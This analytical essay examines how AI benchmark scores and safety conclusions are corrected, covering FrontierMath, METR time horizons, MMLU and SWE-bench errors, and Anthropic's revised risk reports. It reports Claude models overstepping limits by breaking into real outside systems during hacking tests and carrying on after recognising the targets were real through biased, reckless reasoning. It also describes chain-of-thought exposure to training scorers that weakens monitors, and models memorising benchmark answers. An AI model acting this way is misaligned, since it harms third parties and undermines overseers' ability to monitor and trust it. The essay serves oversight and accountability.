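In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers that had attracted a lot of attention online, and asked whether each had been retracted. The models couldn't search the web, but journals had retracted all the papers at least nine months before the models' training data ended. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B answered that 82% of the papers had not been retracted, compared with 84% for Google's Gemma 3 and 88% for DeepSeek R1. When a model identified a retraction, it usually got the details wrong, and often it seemed only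 to have scanned the abstract for a mention of retraction.

The comparison set of 34,070 ordinary articles happened to include three retracted ones, each with "RETRACTED:" at the start of its title. When given the full text, the models identified the retraction in eight of nine answers. This is a very small sample, but it suggests that a label inside the document works much better than relying on a model's memory of the retraction.

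In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free assistants on 15 retracted articles between June and September 2025. For each article, they asked for an overview of the topic, the relevant articles, a summary of the retracted one, whether it had been retracted, and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for eight articles. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, which are marketed specifically for research, did not answer all five correctly for any article. Depending on the tool, topic overviews cited the retracted article without a warning in two to eight of the 15 cases. The scoring was strict, since an answer that called a paper "heavily criticized" but not retracted counted as wrong.

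An assistant can also do well on such tests because it didn't find the paper. *AI misuse of retracted literature* covers 93 questions about retracted stem cell research. ChatGPT-4o based its answer on retracted articles 74 times, Grok 3 did so 53 times and DeepSeek once. ChatGPT was also the best at identifying the specific article behind each question, so DeepSeek may have avoided most of the retracted papers by not recognising them.

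All the models in these tests are more than a year old, and a newer assistant that searches the web would probably do better. But searching helps only if the page the assistant finds has a correction notice. An assistant that opens the first copy of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 card will find the old BrowseComp score and no notice that the company has lowered it.

Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, worries that AI systems doing research with little supervision could build on a wrong result thousands of times before anyone corrects it. Chauhan estimates that searching, writing and automated review together amplify the literature's bias towards positive results by a factor of 2.18 (1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2). The three factors are rounded guesses based on studies of related problems, so their product illustrates how small biases could compound but doesn't measure any real system. Chauhan's proposal to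 score such systems on whether they notice retractions is more useful, because developers could start doing that with existing data.

### Notices that software can read

Readers often miss a retraction because their copy of the paper isn't marked as retracted. Jodi Schneider, who co-wrote the PubMed study, told the Illinois News Bureau that a paper may be available on several websites and that not all of them mark it. About 10% of retraction notices also give no reason. Schneider led a project on the problem. Its report, *Recommendations from the Reducing the Inadvertent Spread of Retracted Science* (Schneider, Woods and colleagues, 2021), helped bring about CREC, a set of recommendations that the US standards body NISO published in 2024. CREC covers how publishers should announce retractions, removals and expressions of concern, and how they should pass the information on to databases. It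 recommends putting "RETRACTED" at the start of the title, which is the label that Thelwall's models detected.

Most systems for tracking retractions and corrections depend on the DOI, a permanent identifier for a document that keeps working if its web address changes. Publishers register DOIs for their articles with Crossref, a non-profit organisation. When a journal retracts an article, it publishes a notice with its own DOI and registers it as an update to the original, with its type and date. Any program can then look up the article's DOI and find the notice. Journals can register corrections and partial retractions in the same way. Some publishers forget to register notices, so Crossref also distributes the Retraction Watch database, which it bought in 2023 and made free. Reference managers such as Zotero use this kind of data to warn users when a paper in their library has been retracted.

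Retraction data helps only if people check it. More than a third of the reviews in Xu and colleagues' study were published after a retraction that the reviewers could have looked up. Replications are also harder to flag than retractions because, as Hardwicke and colleagues note, deciding which studies count as relevant replications takes scientific judgement. An outside rerun of a developer's benchmark would raise the same difficulty, since the two set-ups are seldom identical.

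System cards and launch posts usually have no DOI, so Crossref has no record to attach a notice to, and Zotero can't warn anyone who saved an old copy. But OpenAI has also posted some cards, including the one for GPT OSS, to arXiv, which gives every paper a DOI.

Even a DOI would identify only the whole document, which can run to several hundred pages. If software reported only that Anthropic had corrected the Opus 4.6 card, a reader who had cited one of its benchmark scores couldn't tell whether that score had changed. Developers could solve this by numbering the main claims in each card and publishing a small data file beside it, with the date, old value and new value for every correction. That would work for a developer's own mistakes, but not when a benchmark itself is corrected, because the outdated scores may appear in a dozen companies' documents. Old copies also need a label on the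 first page, because people and AI assistants will keep finding them.

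## What happens to claims when the benchmark behind them is corrected?

When a benchmark turns out to be faulty, every score based on it becomes doubtful, usually through no fault of anyone who quoted it. The benchmark's owner publishes tasks and an answer key, and a developer runs its model on them and reports the score in a launch post. Journalists, forecasters and rival companies then repeat the score. If a tenth of the answers in the key are wrong, the developer and everyone who repeated its score have published a wrong number.

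In 2026 Epoch AI and METR each corrected a widely quoted measurement. Both published dated notices, but the old figures remained in other people's work.

### FrontierMath

A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, and software compares this with Epoch's answer. If Epoch's answer is wrong, or the question leaves out a condition, a model that does the mathematics correctly gets no credit. These errors mostly lower the scores of the best models, because weak models would have failed the problems anyway.

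Epoch fixed a few FrontierMath problems in January 2026, according to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. One problem in Tier 4, the hardest group, had a fault in its grading software, so Epoch could regrade the answers it had stored. In another, the question itself was wrong, so Epoch had to rerun the models, and it reran only those that had scored above 10% on the tier. Epoch also found a misprint in a published sample problem, where it had marked several models wrong for correctly answering the question as printed.

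These repairs fixed little of what was wrong. After the warning in May, Epoch AI released version 2 on 12 June and changed 147 of the 350 problems.

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Share affected | 43% | 38% |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 |

GPT-5.5's score on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from 35.4% to about 75% on version 2 of the benchmark. OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT-5.5* (23 April 2026), reported the first figure, and The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reported the second.

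The corrections can't explain all of that rise. Epoch keeps two Tier 4 problems out of the scoring because they are public, so the April score was 17 out of 48. Epoch repaired at most 12 of the problems that GPT-5.5 had missed. If the model's other answers stayed the same, solving every repaired problem would have brought it to at most 29 of the 41 problems that now count, or 71%. The rest of the rise must come from differences between the two runs, such as the harness, or from luck.

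OpenAI didn't update the April post for at least the first six weeks. A copy saved on 23 July still gives 35.4%, with no note or version number, although a footnote to the same set of results specifies the April 2026 update of another benchmark, MCP Atlas. The post also still gives the old Tier 4 scores for Claude Opus 4.7 (22.9%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (16.7%), so it probably understates how well OpenAI's competitors perform as well.

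Comparing OpenAI's posts makes the gain between models look larger than it was. GPT-5.5 scored 35% on Tier 4 in its own post, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the next model, scored 83% in the September post on GPT-6 Astra. But the scores in the September post are consistent with the 41 problems of version 2, and on the corrected problems the score rose from about 75% to 83%.

The Decoder similarly mixed versions when it compared Fable 5's 88% on version 2 with an early 2026 score of under 10% for Opus 4.5. Most of that gain is real, because Opus 4.5 would have reached only about 39% even if it had solved all 12 repaired problems.

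OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development, and Epoch was criticized for disclosing this late, according to *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Epoch later reported in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* that OpenAI had all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, with solutions to 237 of them, and 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, with their solutions.

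The results don't clearly show that OpenAI's models do better on problems whose solutions the company has. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of these problems on Tiers 1–3, against 42% of the others, but on Tier 4 it solved 25% against 55%. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant, and the faulty problems make both comparisons less reliable. The correction doesn't seem to favour OpenAI, the benchmark's funder, either, since Anthropic's Fable 5 came well ahead of GPT-5.5 on the new version. But OpenAI had more of the answer key than any other developer, so it was the best placed to notice errors in it.

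### METR's time horizons

To find a model's time horizon, METR gives it about 230 tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long a skilled person would take over each. It then fits a curve for the chance *p* that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time *t*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

The 50% time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The slope *β* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR intended to choose the *h* and *β* that made the observed successes and failures most probable. Until March 2026 its code also subtracted a penalty of *β*², which favoured small values of *β* and made every curve a little too flat.

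For a strong model, a flatter curve means a longer time horizon. Suppose a model's results fix its success rate at 70% on three-hour tasks. METR has few tasks longer than that, and none over 30 hours, so the data only weakly constrain the far end of the curve. The curve falls to 50% at 12.3 hours with *β* = 0.6 and at 14.4 hours with *β* = 0.54. A weak model fails most of the tasks, so its results fix the low end of the curve, and flattening tends to shorten its horizon. Models in between changed less.

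METR removed the effect on 3 March 2026 by making the penalty negligible. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, added to its results page on 20 February, fell 17%, from about 14.5 hours to 11 hours 59 minutes, but the model still ranked first. The change of two and a half hours looks small beside the original estimate's 95% confidence interval, which ran from six hours to nearly 98.

METR calculates its intervals by resampling tasks and attempts and refitting the curve each time, which shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of tasks. Each refit included the same penalty, so the interval had the same bias as the estimate.

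METR then tested how far other choices would move the Opus 4.6 figure.

| How METR calculates it | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| With the penalty | about 14.5 hours |
| Without the penalty | 11 h 59 min |
| Without it, and treating every task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 hours |
| Without it, and adjusting for noise in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Without it, and using only unpublished tasks | 7 h 11 min |

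Only the change from the first row to the second corrects an error. The other rows show disputable choices that METR has reasons for not adopting, although some of them matter more than the mistake did. In the third row, giving the model extra successes shortens its horizon because a few failures on very easy tasks flatten the whole curve, much as the penalty did. The measure has since become less reliable. In May, METR added a warning to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR (2026) also reported that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on choices made in the analysis.

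The news site AIgazine reported the old figure of 14.5 hours as METR's highest estimate to date, and a copy of the article saved in May 2026, two months after the fix, still has that number. Updating the number wouldn't solve two other problems in the article. It treats the wide interval as a sign of how variable the model's work is, when the interval measures METR's uncertainty. It also treats the horizon as a measure of what AI can do independently, an interpretation METR specifically warns against on its results page.

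How much harm the old figure does depends on how people use it. Forecasters build on these numbers. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR staff member describes a forecast of a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026, based partly on horizons doubling a little less than twice a year. At that pace, the error in the Opus 4.6 figure equals a bit under two months of progress. One of the original METR study's main authors has written that the long-run doubling rate was always the important result, not any model's exact horizon. The correction hardly affects that rate, but it does affect a headline about a record.

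### Wrong answer keys

MMLU is an older benchmark of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 academic subjects. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) found faults ranging from missing context to copying errors, such as an answer that was B in the source but C in the benchmark. The corrections are in a separate dataset, MMLU-Redux, so anyone who kept using the original was still testing models on the faulty questions.

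On 1 December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder published a preprint identifying more wrong answer keys in MMLU. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that they ran 12 models on 5,406 questions and found 69 where all 12 chose the same answer but the key had a different one. The key was wrong in all 63 cases that the researchers could settle, and the 2024 reviewers had caught only 34 of these. One question asks how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system affects US output. According to the key, net exports and GDP both fall. But the purchase raises consumption by as much as it lowers net exports, so GDP stays the same, as all 12 models answered.

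The method missed 51 of the 85 wrong answer keys that the earlier review had found among these questions, because they didn't produce a unanimous objection. With the 29 new ones, there are at least 114 known errors, or 2.1% of the questions, which is enough to matter when the leading models are a point apart.

Agreement among models doesn't prove that a benchmark's answer key is wrong, so someone still has to check the questions. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), which covers tests with images, found that when two models both made a mistake, they picked the same wrong option in 64–74% of cases, compared with about 26% if their mistakes were unrelated.

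Correcting a benchmark's answer key often leaves the ranking of models unchanged. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested 12 models on medical questions. Claude Opus 5.5 audited 612 of the questions without seeing the models' answers, and a second reviewer tried to defend each keyed answer that Claude doubted. Dropping the 125 questions that failed this check raised every model's accuracy by two to three points, and the order changed only for two DeepSeek models that had been tied. But the audit covered every question that no model solved and only 60 of the questions that every model solved. Removing mostly hard questions raises scores even if their keys are right, so some of the gain may be artificial.

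### Coding benchmarks that OpenAI recommended and then dropped

SWE-bench gives a model a real bug report from a software project, asks it to fix the code, and checks the fix with hidden tests. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of these tasks and kept 500 that seemed fair. This set, SWE-bench Verified, became a standard part of model launches.

OpenAI then checked its own work in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved reliably, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of those tasks (about 82, or 16% of the benchmark). Many tests checked for details that the bug report never mentioned. For one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that gives the function another name fails.

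If all 82 tasks were impossible, a model that solved every fair task would score about 84%. The best published score was 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them included details from the software's later release notes. All the models OpenAI tested could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions from memory. The faulty tests lowered scores and the memorised answers raised them, so nobody can work out the correct scores from the old ones. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, asked other developers to stop too, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which Scale AI had built.

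The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, also announced in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that its public dashboard would now track that benchmark. In July, less than five months after recommending SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI published *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. OpenAI wrote, "we retract our earlier recommendation", which is plainer than most corrections in system cards.

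The top score on SWE-Bench Pro was 80.3%, or about 587 of its 731 tasks. OpenAI's automated review found 200 broken tasks and its engineers found 249, which leaves at most 531 sound ones. At least 56 of the successes must be on tasks that OpenAI considers broken. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' edit histories.

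### Who should act?

The argument for leaving corrections to the benchmark's owner is that nobody else can make them. Epoch keeps most of its problems secret, so a developer that suspects an error usually can't check. An owner can also rescore every model the same way, whereas developers would each do it differently. Owners have less excuse for neglecting errors than they used to, because Truong's *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* describes an efficient way to identify bad questions, and OpenAI notes that AI models now make such checks far easier. But an owner can't edit a company's launch post, and the academics who wrote an old benchmark may have stopped maintaining it years ago.

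The argument for having the developer correct the claim is that the developer made it. It chose the benchmark, used the score to sell a product, and controls the page. A developer could object that it made no mistake, and that it therefore has nothing to correct under ICMJE's test, which is whether the authors should have recognised the error. It could also argue that "35.4% on FrontierMath" accurately reported a test that took place. That defence works only if the post names the benchmark version, because otherwise readers will take the number as the model's score on the current version.

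Developers also shouldn't be the only judges of benchmarks. When OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-Bench Pro, the latest scores in its GPT-5.5 post showed Claude Opus 4.7 ahead of GPT-5.5, 64.3% to 58.6%. OpenAI's audit seems careful, and it published the counts, but a company has more incentive to investigate a benchmark on which it trails a competitor.

Some developers leave the problem to the reader. In its GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 cards, OpenAI warns that scores published elsewhere may not be comparable with the new ones, but this doesn't help anyone reading an old card.

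It seems best for the benchmark's owner and the developer to divide the work. The owner should number its versions, keep the old ones available, and publish old and new scores side by side for each model. Epoch did the first two, and its old page has the word "old" in the title. METR's list of updates has one line on its March fix, without any figures. The developer should name the version beside every score and, when the owner publishes a correction, add a dated line to the old post with a link. That takes a few minutes and no new testing. Rerunning the test makes sense only when a decision depends on the score. Sometimes it's impossible, because fixing a faulty question requires fresh answers and the developer may have retired the model.

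## What should happen when a safety conclusion turns out to be wrong?

When Epoch AI found errors in FrontierMath, it could fix the problems and run the models again, but a safety conclusion has no answer key to fix. For example, to conclude that a model is unlikely to sabotage its developer's research, staff combine test results, records of the model at work, knowledge of how they trained it, and judgement about what they may have missed. An error in any of these can undermine the conclusion without changing any published score.

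Companies also decide whether to release a model partly based on these conclusions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, requires each risk report to explain whether the benefits of the company's models justify their risks, and the chief executive and one other officer make the final decision. A company that relied on a wrong safety conclusion may have released a model it should have held back, and correcting the document doesn't undo the release. The harm can be greater than when a wrong benchmark score leads someone to buy the wrong product.

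Outsiders can rarely check the reasoning behind a safety conclusion. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes how Anthropic wrote its first full argument that one of its models was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against its developer's intentions. The 60-page argument took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people, most of which no outsider could collect.

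An error in a safety conclusion about one model tends to cast doubt on conclusions about others, because a developer builds several models with the same data, code and staff. Anthropic revised three sets of safety conclusions in 2026 and had to re-examine more than one model each time. Other companies may have made similar mistakes, but Anthropic publishes more of the detail outsiders need to see them.

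### What Claude believed

The three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 happened during hacking tests of three Claude models. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. The company mostly blamed the test set-up rather than the models' conduct, judging the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure".

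That diagnosis depended on a claim about what the models believed. Anthropic wrote that Claude had believed the real systems were part of the exercise, and its evidence was that the models had written this in their chain of thought. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that belief as fact the same day. Anthropic also noted that Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, had carried on after recognising that its target was real, while the newest, an unreleased research model, had stopped. The company warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison, but still listed the newer model's restraint among its reasons for "cautious optimism".

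Anthropic withdrew the diagnosis in two steps. On 31 August it added "two alignment issues" to its explanation. In its September reassessment, which also covered the fourth incident, it named two forms of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to continue a task even when this could do harm. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

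To test those beliefs, Anthropic's staff restarted each model from chosen points in the record, changed the evidence it saw, and checked whether it acted differently. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it thought the systems were simulated, hints that they were real should have made it stop. The hints made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Staff also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, without the history of the task, and those copies were much more likely to recognise that a system was real.

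| Model | Anthropic's account in July | Anthropic's account in September |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Reasoned its way to the false belief that the internet was simulated | Disregarded strong evidence that it was real, and kept attacking when the evidence became clearer |
| Internal research model | Stopped when it realised that its target was real | Carried on in most reruns, so stopping may have been luck |
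| Claude Opus 4.7 | Kept attacking a target it had recognised as real | The same, but attacked significantly less often when given clues that nobody had authorised it |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Not reported | Broke into outside systems in January 2026; Anthropic had not yet studied this in depth |

The reassuring comparison between the models therefore no longer held once the diagnosis proved wrong. In July, the oldest model had looked worst and the newest best. By September, Anthropic was most worried about Mythos 5, and the research model's restraint no longer provided much reassurance.

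Parts of the July post were right. The misconfiguration was real, and Anthropic still thinks the incidents would not have happened if its partner had sealed the test environments. It also found no sign that any model had goals beyond its assigned task or tried to hide its actions. The mistake was inferring what the models believed from what they wrote. The post itself contained a warning sign, since it reported that Mythos 5 had recognized early on that its plan would be a real attack if the internet were real, and had then reasoned the concern away.

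When Anthropic ran its new automated monitors on the old records, the one that reads the chain of thought failed in the same way. It missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to treat the systems as simulated. Correcting the diagnosis therefore revealed a weakness in a safeguard, which correcting a benchmark score would rarely do.

Anthropic then tested newer models in a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. These rates are hard to interpret because the newer models acted only after writing that the environment was simulated, which was correct this time.

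Outsiders prompted much of this. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had attacked Hugging Face, and it found the fourth incident while preparing for METR's investigation. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter of 2 September that Anthropic had not answered whether the three incidents were the only ones. Anthropic reported the fourth a week later without crediting the letter. It had come across the missing records in August, but its post of 31 August mentions only three incidents from its own tests. Casar also objected that nobody outside the company could evaluate its assurances about safeguards without the logs. Anthropic has published the record of the Mythos 5 incident, so outsiders can check the most serious case.

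Anthropic had promised updates but was slow to correct the July post itself. A copy saved on 9 September, the day of the full reassessment, still has the original diagnosis, and its only correction, from 3 August, concerns the name of an evaluation. The 31 August post appears there only in a list of related articles. Anthropic should have put a notice beside the diagnosis as soon as it stopped believing that diagnosis.

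### Written reasoning and the reward signal

The chain of thought is less useful as evidence if training has taught the model to make it look good. In reinforcement learning, a program or another model scores each attempt at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the scorer sees the chain of thought, training can therefore teach the model to hide its real reasoning. Anthropic tries to keep scorers from seeing the chain of thought, but has disclosed several failures to do so.

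Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes three such incidents. (Redwood is a non-profit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy, and CoT stands for chain of thought.) The earliest involved Claude Opus 4, whose reasoning was also exposed during training. Redwood attributes the confusion about this to miscommunication and to Anthropic's unclear priorities about whether to avoid such exposure. Anthropic and METR clarified the matter in a pilot risk report, where Anthropic (2025) noted that it had edited the text after METR and an internal team reviewed it, to clarify the existing situation.

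In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed a technical error that had exposed the model's reasoning in a small number of episodes (attempts at a training task) near the end of training. Redwood puts the share at under 0.01%. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed a separate error that had exposed the reasoning in about 8% of episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. This second error had also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, which were already on sale, so the disclosure in the Opus 4.6 card had been incomplete.

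The estimates changed again in August. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes new figures of 0.2% for Opus 4.6, 5.1% for Mythos Preview, 1.4% for Opus 4.7, 0.27% for Opus 4.8, and 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Opus 4.6 figure is more than twenty times the one Redwood gives for the first error. The Mythos Preview figure fell, possibly because the new estimates count only the episodes that Anthropic trained on. thezvi treats all of the figures as lower bounds, which is reasonable because Anthropic admits that it had thought almost every source of exposure was gone and then found more.

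Redwood argues that Anthropic should have changed its process after the first technical error, and that checking would have been cheap. If somebody had read exactly what the scorer received in 100 randomly chosen episodes, they would probably have found the larger error. The arithmetic supports this. If a share *q* of episodes is faulty, the chance that a sample of *n* includes at least one is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

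If an error affects 8% of episodes, a random sample of 100 has a more than 99.9% chance of including at least one affected episode. The chance falls to 18% if the error affects 0.2% of episodes, and to 1% if it affects 0.01%. Anthropic could easily have missed the first error this way, but a sample of Mythos Preview's training would almost certainly have revealed the second. Catching a 0.2% error with 95% confidence would take about 1,500 episodes. Redwood also suggests an automatic check that changes only the chain of thought in a random episode and tests whether the score changes. It estimates that a reasonably reliable process would have taken one or two people a couple of weeks, though it describes its account of events inside Anthropic as speculation.

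Redwood criticised the errors but acknowledges that they did little damage to Anthropic's published conclusions, because the company's risk reports didn't rely much on readable reasoning. It doesn't think the errors represent Anthropic's safety work in general, and it guesses that they aren't the main reason Claude models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do. It thanked Anthropic for disclosing the errors, since outsiders would otherwise have had nothing to scrutinise, and encouraged it to keep doing so.

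In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month, rebuilt the system, and flagged more than 10% of the environments for various problems. But it can't undo the training of models already released. According to thezvi, Anthropic believes that the exposure substantially reduced how well a monitor can catch Mythos Preview misbehaving by reading its reasoning, though it sees no evidence that the reasoning became less truthful. Redwood adds that later models might inherit the problem if a company trains them on the affected models' writing.

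When a company finds an error like this, it needs to fix the cause and list the conclusions that relied on the damaged evidence. That list should include the July diagnosis, which depended on the written reasoning of Mythos 5, a model whose reasoning had been exposed in an estimated 2.7% of episodes. The exposure was one more reason not to take the model's account of itself at face value, though this doesn't show that exposure caused the biased reasoning, and Anthropic found no single cause.

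### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic published the first of its regular risk reports, *Risk Report* (2026), in February 2026 and the second on 14 August. The second report changed three verdicts from "very low" to "low", for different reasons.

| Risk of catastrophe from | February | August | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned models in high-stakes settings | very low | low | Anthropic became less certain after the incidents in its hacking tests |
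| Biological and chemical weapons | very low | low, and low for February as well | Anthropic found a gap in its safeguards that had already existed in February |
| Automated research | very low | low, with less confidence than before | Models became more capable |

Only the conclusion about weapons is openly presented as a correction. Anthropic runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that a software setting switched these filters off from May 2025 to April 2026 for the outside workers who rate and test the models. About 50,000 people had access in that period and exchanged about 133 million messages with the models. The setting also turned off the logging that might have revealed the problem.

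Anthropic then used Claude Sonnet 5 to search everything those people had written. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the test conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased the real danger, but that it made other unknown gaps more likely. It retroactively changed the February verdict because that report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

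This is how a correction to a safety conclusion should work. Anthropic identified the wrong verdict, explained why it was wrong and replaced it, even though the error had caused no apparent harm. But the correction was late and not prominent enough. It appeared four months after the gap closed in April. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) led with an unreleased model and the misalignment rating, as did most of the coverage, and thezvi found the changed February verdict in section 4.6.1 of a 186-page report.

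Anthropic's policy may have contributed to the delay. The company has to publish a risk report every three to six months, and each report must describe any notable departures from the safeguards described in the previous one. Between reports, it promises an analysis only when a new model is significantly more capable or, if the company uses it internally, poses significantly greater risks. It doesn't promise one when it discovers that an earlier verdict was wrong.

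The change in the misalignment rating is harder to classify as an update or a correction. Anthropic wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low" and that it had raised the rating because it was less certain of them. If so, the February rating was reasonable when published, and the change is an update. But in September Anthropic disclosed that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. Anthropic's staff didn't know this when they published the February report, so they weren't being dishonest. But the evidence was in their records, so the February rating may need a correction too. Anthropic's preliminary view is that the January incident was no more severe than the others, so the rating might have been the same if staff had known about it.

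METR had already challenged the February verdict on the risk from automated research, which is that AI speeds up science, including AI research itself, faster than society can cope. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, based partly on material that Anthropic had not published, concluded that the report didn't adequately support its verdict, but left open whether the risk was in fact higher. METR (2026) corrected its review more openly than is usual in this field, publishing both the original and an updated version with an appendix listing the differences, so readers can see how its opinion changed.

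None of these ratings has a number, so they are hard to check or correct precisely. thezvi points out that "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions, and says he would be inclined to call the misalignment risk medium. In April, Anthropic rated the misalignment risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models", without saying how close that was to "low".

Developers can express risk in numbers, at least as rough ranges. thezvi reports Anthropic's August estimates for the chance that somebody creates and uses an unprecedented biological weapon. Anthropic estimated a 1–10% chance that any one potential attacker tries, a 1–10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5–20% chance per decade that the result is then used or released. Multiplying the low ends gives 1 in 200,000 per attacker, and multiplying the high ends gives 1 in 500. With ten potential attackers,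 the risk becomes roughly 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, the range that thezvi quotes. thezvi thinks several of these inputs are much too low, and readers who agree can substitute their own and see how much the estimate changes, which they couldn't do if the risk were described only as "very low".

Anthropic also had a Claude model review the August report before publication, with access to internal messages and documents. According to The Next Web, the model described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that Anthropic had removed an informative incident entirely when it could have published an outline. It also revealed that senior staff had disagreed about raising the misalignment rating. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but didn't have time to revise the report to address them in more detail. Claude is not independent of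 Anthropic, but its criticisms gave readers information they would not otherwise have had.

### Accurate data under a reassuring summary

Critics sometimes accept every figure in a system card and still object to its conclusion. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos 5 and found it about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The new model was also worse at resisting instructions that an attacker had hidden in text, and it handled conversations about self-harm less well. Anthropic reported all of this in the card, but Simula objects that it did so quietly, under a reassuring headline, and calls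 this the clearest sign that the card presents the model as better than the evidence shows.

Anthropic could reply that a summary has to weigh all the results. A model can get worse on three tests and still be safer overall, and a sevenfold increase may matter little if the starting rate was tiny. Simula also found that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and Google about how its models compare with competitors', and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 had similar regressions. So the dispute is partly about emphasis, which ICMJE would handle through published letters rather than a correction notice.

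Many people read only the summary, so a summary that leads them to believe safety improved across the board misinforms them even if every table is right. The developer can settle the factual part of a dispute over the summary by checking whether it mentions the largest declines. If it doesn't, the developer can add them in a sentence without conceding anything about the overall verdict. Whether the model is still safe enough to release is a matter of judgement, and the developer can reasonably respond to criticism on that point by linking to it and explaining why it disagrees.

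Later evidence slightly favours Simula. In September Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was an outlier among its models for recklessness and biased reasoning. Those tests measured different behaviour from the tests in the card, so they don't prove that the June summary was wrong, but they are a reason to give a sevenfold increase more prominence.

### Early facts and early explanations

Anthropic blamed the mistaken diagnosis on its wish to disclose quickly, which had also led it to miss the fourth incident. The experiments that overturned the diagnosis took until September. If Anthropic had waited for them, other developers would have gone about six more weeks without knowing about a fault they might share.

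Anthropic could have published early and still been accurate, because its post mixed two kinds of claim. Most of the facts about what happened have held up, including which models were involved, what they had been told and how the internet connection came to be open. The claim about what the models believed was an explanation, and Anthropic had tested it only by reading what they wrote. If Anthropic had reported that Claude "wrote that it believed" the systems were simulated, it would have had much less to withdraw and could have published just as quickly.

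There are good reasons to include some explanation in an early disclosure. Other companies need to know what to check, and leaving out the cause invites speculation. The finding about the misconfiguration was useful and well supported. But Anthropic used its diagnosis to distinguish its incidents from OpenAI's, in a list of differences at the end of the post. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that comparison, so it should have held the diagnosis to a higher standard than the rest of the post.

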